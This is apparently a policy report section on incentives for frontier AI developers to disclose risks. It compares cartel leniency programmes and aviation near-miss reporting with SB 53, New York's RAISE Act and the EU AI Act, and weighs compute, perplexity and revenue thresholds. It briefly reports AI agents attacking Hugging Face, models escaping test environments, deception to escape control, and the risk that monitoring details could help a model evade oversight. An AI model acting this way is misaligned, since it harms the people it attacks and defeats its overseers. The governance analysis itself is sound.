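People also need to know what they will get for confessing. Under the American leniency programme of 1978, a firm that confessed before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but only if prosecutors agreed. According to the Department of Justice's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program*, few firms applied, and the programme did not lead to the detection of a single international cartel. The 1993 version made immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation, and extended it to managers who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Greater certainty cannot explain the whole increase, because the reform also allowed firms to apply after an investigation had started. But *The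 Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), a submission from the business group Business at OECD, argues that firms are more likely to come forward if the conditions and benefits are clear.

A promise of leniency from one official is less valuable if somebody else can use the report against the firm. Victims of a cartel can sue its members for damages, and a firm that confessed is an easy first target because it seldom appeals against the authority's decision. EU law therefore prevents people suing for damages from obtaining leniency statements. Under an American law of 2004, a successful leniency applicant owes no more than the actual damage, while other cartel members can owe three times as much.

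Lapenta describes a laboratory experiment in which participants confessed less often when victims could sue, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lawsuits cannot fully explain the recent fall in applications, because applications fell similarly in the United States, which had not changed its rules on damages.

The case for sending reports to a separate body rests mostly on aviation. In slides about its system, NASA (2021) calls independence "necessary for trust building", and the FAA thought so too when it let NASA receive the reports instead. Nobody seems to have compared this arrangement with one in which the regulator receives the reports itself. The EPA and the Justice Department receive reports directly, and many companies still come forward. These companies want a settlement, so they have to identify themselves. A separate recipient is probably most useful when the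 regulator needs to know what went wrong but not who did it.

### Reports on things that no rule forbids

Pilots, polluters and cartel members report breaches of existing rules, and a regulator can reward them because it controls the penalty. A developer who fears a future rule has not broken it, so the regulator has no fine to reduce. The developer worries that lawmakers will use its report to write the rule, and the officials who receive the report cannot promise that the legislature will ignore the subject. They could agree to keep the information from anyone drafting rules, but that would defeat much of the purpose of collecting it.

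Aviation reports contribute to new requirements. The FAA uses them to correct defects and says they may help to plan the future air traffic system. Pilots can accept this because a new rule would apply to all of them, and because NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so one pilot's silence would make almost no difference to whether the FAA adopted the rule. By contrast, a report from a company with one of the world's few frontier AI models could be the main evidence for a rule that would apply mostly to that company.

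Innes and Sam (2008) note that firms that cut pollution voluntarily may hope either to head off stricter standards or to bring them about at their rivals' expense. A report to a regulator could serve either purpose. A developer that expects to cope well with a rule needs little encouragement to report, so any reward should be designed for developers that expect the rule to hurt them.

Confidentiality would protect an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. NASA can keep one pilot among thousands anonymous by deleting a name, but a description of an unusually capable model would identify its developer to anyone who follows the industry. A separate recipient could still combine information from several companies and publish only general findings. This would work better for reports of incidents, since many companies may have similar ones, than for reports of a capability that only one company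 has.

Limits on how a government can use self-reports are easier to transfer to AI. A government could use the reports to write general rules but promise not to use a company's own report to punish it, suspend its model or help people sue it. The voluntary review of cryptography papers gave researchers a similar protection, since they could refuse any change the NSA requested. The race to confess is harder to transfer because it depends on having accomplices who might confess first. A company working alone has none, though its employees can put some of the same pressure on it if they are free to talk to the government.

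The government can also offer this discount by promising a lighter version of the future rule to those who come forward early, much as Safe Harbor agreements limit landowners' obligations. In the hiding model's original example, which has no penalty for hiding, disclosure becomes the better choice if the rule costs disclosers less than about 83 instead of 100, a discount of 17 per cent. If the developer sees only an even chance that the government will keep its promise, and expects the full rule otherwise, the discount has to be twice as large, about 33 per cent. A promise in a statute would be more believable than one from an agency whose next head could withdraw it, but a later Congress could also repeal the statute.

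## Disclosure rules for frontier AI

The main AI laws require the largest developers to disclose certain information, but they keep the most sensitive reports confidential. California and the European Union already have such laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of them offers lighter rules to developers that disclose early.

### The laws in December 2026

California's law, SB 53, grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's decision in 2024 to veto a stricter bill and ask a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims.

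New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allows the European Commission to fine their developers from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign.

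| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Extra duties for large companies | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | None based on revenue |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
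| Internal use of models | Confidential risk summary, normally every three months | Confidential risk summary every three months | Described in the report on each model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it makes the model available to others, but requires no public report for a model that stays in-house. A large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which means roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

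Officials learn more. A large developer has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It also has to publish a framework, a general plan for managing such risks, which must cover internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. Legislators dropped this and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York will require similar confidential summaries, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

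European duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which may be long before release. Under the code, developers are also expected to disclose how they have used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. It is less clear whether any of this applies to a model that the company never intends to sell.

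### What a company can still leave out

In 2026, agents based on an internal OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Pilots can report near misses to NASA in exchange for protection, but SB 53 has no equivalent for AI companies. The law's confidentiality clause covers reports of critical incidents, so a company that volunteers a report of a lesser one cannot be sure it will stay private.

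The wording also gives developers some reason not to look for problems. The 15 days to report an incident start when the developer discovers it, so a developer that monitors its models less will have fewer incidents to report. The summaries cover "any assessment" of internal risk, and a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The law requires a company to follow its published framework, so it cannot simply drop tests it has promised, but it writes that framework itself. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 because it "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

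Even candid reports may be hard to compare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that California and the EU leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined, and that experts disagree on which are best. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, still considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument seems fair for the content of safety plans, but it is a weaker defence of the narrow definition of an incident, which legislators could widen without telling anybody how to build a model.

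The American fines are too small to matter much on their own. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and if the state discovered one unreported incident in five, the average fine per unreported incident would be $200,000. A large American company probably worries more about its reputation, or about what angry legislators would do next, than about the fine. In Europe, by contrast, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million.

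Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires independent audits of AI companies' safety practices, under SB 315, signed in July 2026, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for checking whether a developer follows its own framework, according to the law firm Akerman. Lawmakers in both states included outside evaluation in earlier versions of their bills but later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

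Employees can reveal some of what developers conceal. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing workers who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If a worker shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give workers who use it monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

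However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the safeguards. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law if they see a violation, but they have much less protection if they notice something dangerous that is legal. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act, while the EU's general rules on whistleblowers have covered the AI Act since August 2026.

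### Reports that may lead to stricter rules

A developer also has to consider that a report could lead to a new rule even if it stays confidential. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public-records law, but the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. *Trust but Verify* describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy.

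The internal-use summaries are somewhat better protected. SB 53's permission to pass on reports does not cover them, and only officials with a specific need may read them. Those officials could still become alarmed and recommend a stricter law.

Recent proposals in California give this worry a practical basis. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for compulsory safety standards, independent testing during training and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. The governor's announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, and the companies themselves had published many such incidents.

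Expectations about regulation changed quickly. A CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026 found that shutdown powers had little support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained them. By September, New York's governor was saying that the state could require a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*). A company that registers in New York this winter will start reporting under a mild law while expecting a harsher one, and its reports may help to justify the harsher law.

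The ratchet effect applies here too, but some companies want stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Other companies may hope that the state laws will disappear. The Trump administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress may override them. A company that expects a duty to end within a year has little reason to build a good system for complying with it.

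### Compute thresholds and the firms just below them

Most of these duties apply only to models above a compute threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips can reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP within days and the American threshold of 10^26 in about a month. A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would pass the European threshold but not the American one. The European Commission can also designate models below its threshold that it considers a systemic risk.

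A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it begins, so it can tell in advance whether a disclosure rule based on training compute will apply. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the group thought training compute might be the most attractive trigger for this kind of law. The group cautioned against using features of the company, such as its number of employees, because this might miss important developers.

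Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) found that unusually many firms stopped just short of 50, and estimated that the regulations were equivalent in cost to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later found that part of this cluster came from firms that had reached the threshold but under-reported their size to the authorities.

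A developer that really trains a smaller model reduces the risk that the law addresses, at least slightly, while one that under-reports its computing has a larger model and no oversight. French officials could check a firm's declaration against its payroll records. For AI, the nearest equivalents are cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use, and a company that owns its data centres controls most of those records.

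Bunching just below the threshold makes sense only for a firm that would gain little by exceeding it. Suppose complying with a disclosure law costs $5 million. A developer that planned to exceed the threshold by a tenth might gain only $2 million from the extra training, so it would trim the run. One that planned a run ten times larger might lose $500 million by staying below, so it would comply. The leading companies are therefore unlikely to bunch below 10^26 FLOP under the present laws. Smaller companies might, especially if a licensing requirement or a ban replaced the disclosure rule.

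Companies can also change how they reach a given level of ability. SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The EU also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, but neither law can easily count everything. Suppose a company trains a very large model for its own staff and releases only a smaller one trained on the large model's answers. If the smaller model is below 10^26 FLOP, the company might not have to publish a report on either model under California law. It would still have to give the state a confidential summary of the larger model's risks.

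A threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the rules will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. These are sensible tests, but a company that is just below the threshold today still has to guess where the threshold will be next year.

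### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, and there are N of them, then

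perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives the two words of a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because better models have lower scores, the proposed limit would be a minimum perplexity that no model could go below until its developer had met the conditions.

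This has an advantage over a compute threshold, which misses improvements that come from better algorithms. Those improvements would lower a model's perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

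A developer could game a perplexity test by making all of the model's predictions less confident in the same way, without changing its first choice for each word. The model's measured perplexity would rise, but it could still do almost everything it could before. The score also depends on the passage, so a developer that knew the test could leave similar text out of the training data. An evaluator with direct access to the model and a secret set of passages could prevent some of this. Perplexity would then be a useful warning sign but a poor trigger for a costly rule, because companies would have a strong reason to distort it.

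### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should apply to companies instead of individual models, because much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it guards its models and uses them in research. Lawmakers would also not have to define when one model ends and the next begins. The FRONTIER Act's spending trigger follows this approach.

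Spending is harder to hide than a training run. Accountants audit it, investors ask about it, and in the United States a company that understates its research may lose tax relief. Revenue is also easy to check, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. But a company can do dangerous research without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP without becoming a "large" developer under SB 53. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to send summaries of its internal risks and would not be subject to the fines. A revenue test therefore exempts the kind of company most able to work in stealth, which a spending test would cover.

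Splitting a company into several smaller ones should not help it stay under SB 53's revenue threshold, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. But a determined owner can still make affiliations hard to trace, as Binance did with its network of companies.

### How the proposed rules would change the incentive to hide

In the hiding model, a developer hides a capability if

pC > B + K + q(C + F)

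In the original example, which had a one-in-five chance of discovery and no penalty, the left side was 60 and the right side was 50, so the developer hid.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan would change some of these quantities in ways that favour disclosure and others in ways that favour concealment. Evaluators inside the companies would raise q, the chance of discovery, because they would be likely to notice an undeclared model. In the example, disclosure becomes the better choice once q passes 30 per cent. The plan would also let the government block risky training, which raises C, the cost of the rule. If C doubles to 200, q has to pass 45 per cent before disclosure is the better choice. If the government gained the power to block training long before it had good evaluators, companies would therefore have more reason to hide than they do now.

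Evaluators could also fail in less obvious ways. Staff might move sensitive work to a team or subsidiary that the evaluators do not visit. Evaluators who spend years at a company may come to share its outlook, or hope for a job there.

Amodei's waiting period, during which a company could not use a new model to help build a stronger one, would give developers a reason to avoid declaring a model finished. A developer might update one model every week and argue that none of the updates is a new model, or describe research as testing. The law would need to define a new model by how much its abilities had improved, which is difficult to measure.

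Anthropic's leaked bill would make disclosure safer for a developer. According to Stanciuc's report, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore expect to lose less under the rule and have less reason to hide capabilities. But such a high standard may leave the government unable to act on a danger it learns about. The bill would also let evaluators work without a licence, which might leave q low if companies chose undemanding ones. It would override some state laws, possibly including some of their disclosure duties, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

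Patel's amendment to the waiting period would require a model to be public for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. He hopes this would alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and stop one company from getting far ahead in private. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release and make the public version refuse to help with advanced AI research.

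Patel's rule would make release much more valuable to the developer, because the right to use the model for research would depend on it. Suppose this use is worth 50. A company that hides the model and obeys the rule gives up the 50, which raises the right side of the inequality from 50 to 100. Hiding is then no longer worthwhile, even if disclosure is certain to bring regulation. If the company instead uses the model secretly, it loses the 50 only if somebody finds out. This adds just 10 to the right side (0.2 × 50), making the two sides equal at 60. Patel's rule, like any other rule about internal use, would therefore need inspectors or a serious penalty.

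It could also lead companies to release models before they are safe, since each day they waited would delay the next model. A company might technically comply with the rule by offering the model at a very high price, or by releasing a version so restricted that the public learned little from it.

Another idea is to make each company offer its internal models to researchers at rival companies. A company would gain less from the best research tool if its competitors could use it too, which might reduce the pressure to race. Rivals would also be well qualified to notice dangerous behaviour or a deliberately weakened copy. In the model, however, the obligation raises C, because a company that admits to using a new model internally loses its exclusive use of it, and so would be tempted to call it an experiment. Sharing could also speed up AI development in the short term by helping companies that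 are behind.

Charnock and colleagues propose a gentler rule, based on a table of what companies should disclose about models that they use for sensitive internal work. It covers the models' capabilities, their uses, the safety measures and the company's own governance. If a company cannot answer everything, they would give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
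- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. Keeping the details confidential makes disclosure less damaging commercially, which raises B, the benefit of disclosure, in the model. It does little to lower p, the chance that disclosure leads to a rule. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate, and that pressure to disclose might discourage companies from examining themselves closely.

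Charnock and colleagues think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because written reports create a record that others can check later. This seems too optimistic, since a record deters false statements only if someone can eventually compare it with the facts, and Charnock and colleagues say that outsiders without access to internal models would struggle to do so. Their table would be more useful with the audits that Illinois requires.

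Safe harbours from liability could protect either outside researchers or developers. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the California experts recommended protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith, and making developers liable for known risks they hide. This raises both q and F, the penalty for hiding. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would instead have given developers with an independent safety certificate a defence against some lawsuits. That would make disclosure to the certifier less risky for developers. It might also lead them to look for the most lenient certifier, and make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation.

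A narrower safe harbour would prevent plaintiffs from using a company's own incident report against it, but still let them sue on other evidence. This would remove one reason to stay silent, while the company could still be held liable for the harm. It would not reassure a developer whose main fear is a new law.

### Objections on cost, security and capture

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work of disclosure to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting system. Later reports could reuse material from existing safety documents. They do not estimate how much money or staff time disclosure would take, but the amount is unlikely to be a problem for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

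The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected to the Illinois bill because nobody yet had the infrastructure to audit frontier AI credibly. The group lobbies for start-ups and has an interest in lighter rules, but the point is reasonable, especially while experts disagree about how to assess the risks. California has since passed laws to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. Governments are also short of staff. New York's oversight office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, less than four months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect. The state's attorney general created a separate enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

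The security objection is stronger for detailed reports than for general ones. A government office with files on every leading company's internal models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Details of how a company monitors its models could also help a badly behaved model evade the monitoring. SB 53 restricts access to the internal-use summaries. It also lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from public documents if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure system that financial regulators already use. That would help states with few experts but also give more people access to the reports.

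If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, its competitors may hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest giving such figures only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones that resembled what companies already did, and that Anthropic had published a model framework for legislators. Few people understand frontier AI well, and they move easily between companies, universities and government. Three people changed jobs after finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives the companies'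 reports, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves do not prove bias, but they make it harder to find an evaluator whom both the companies and their critics will trust.
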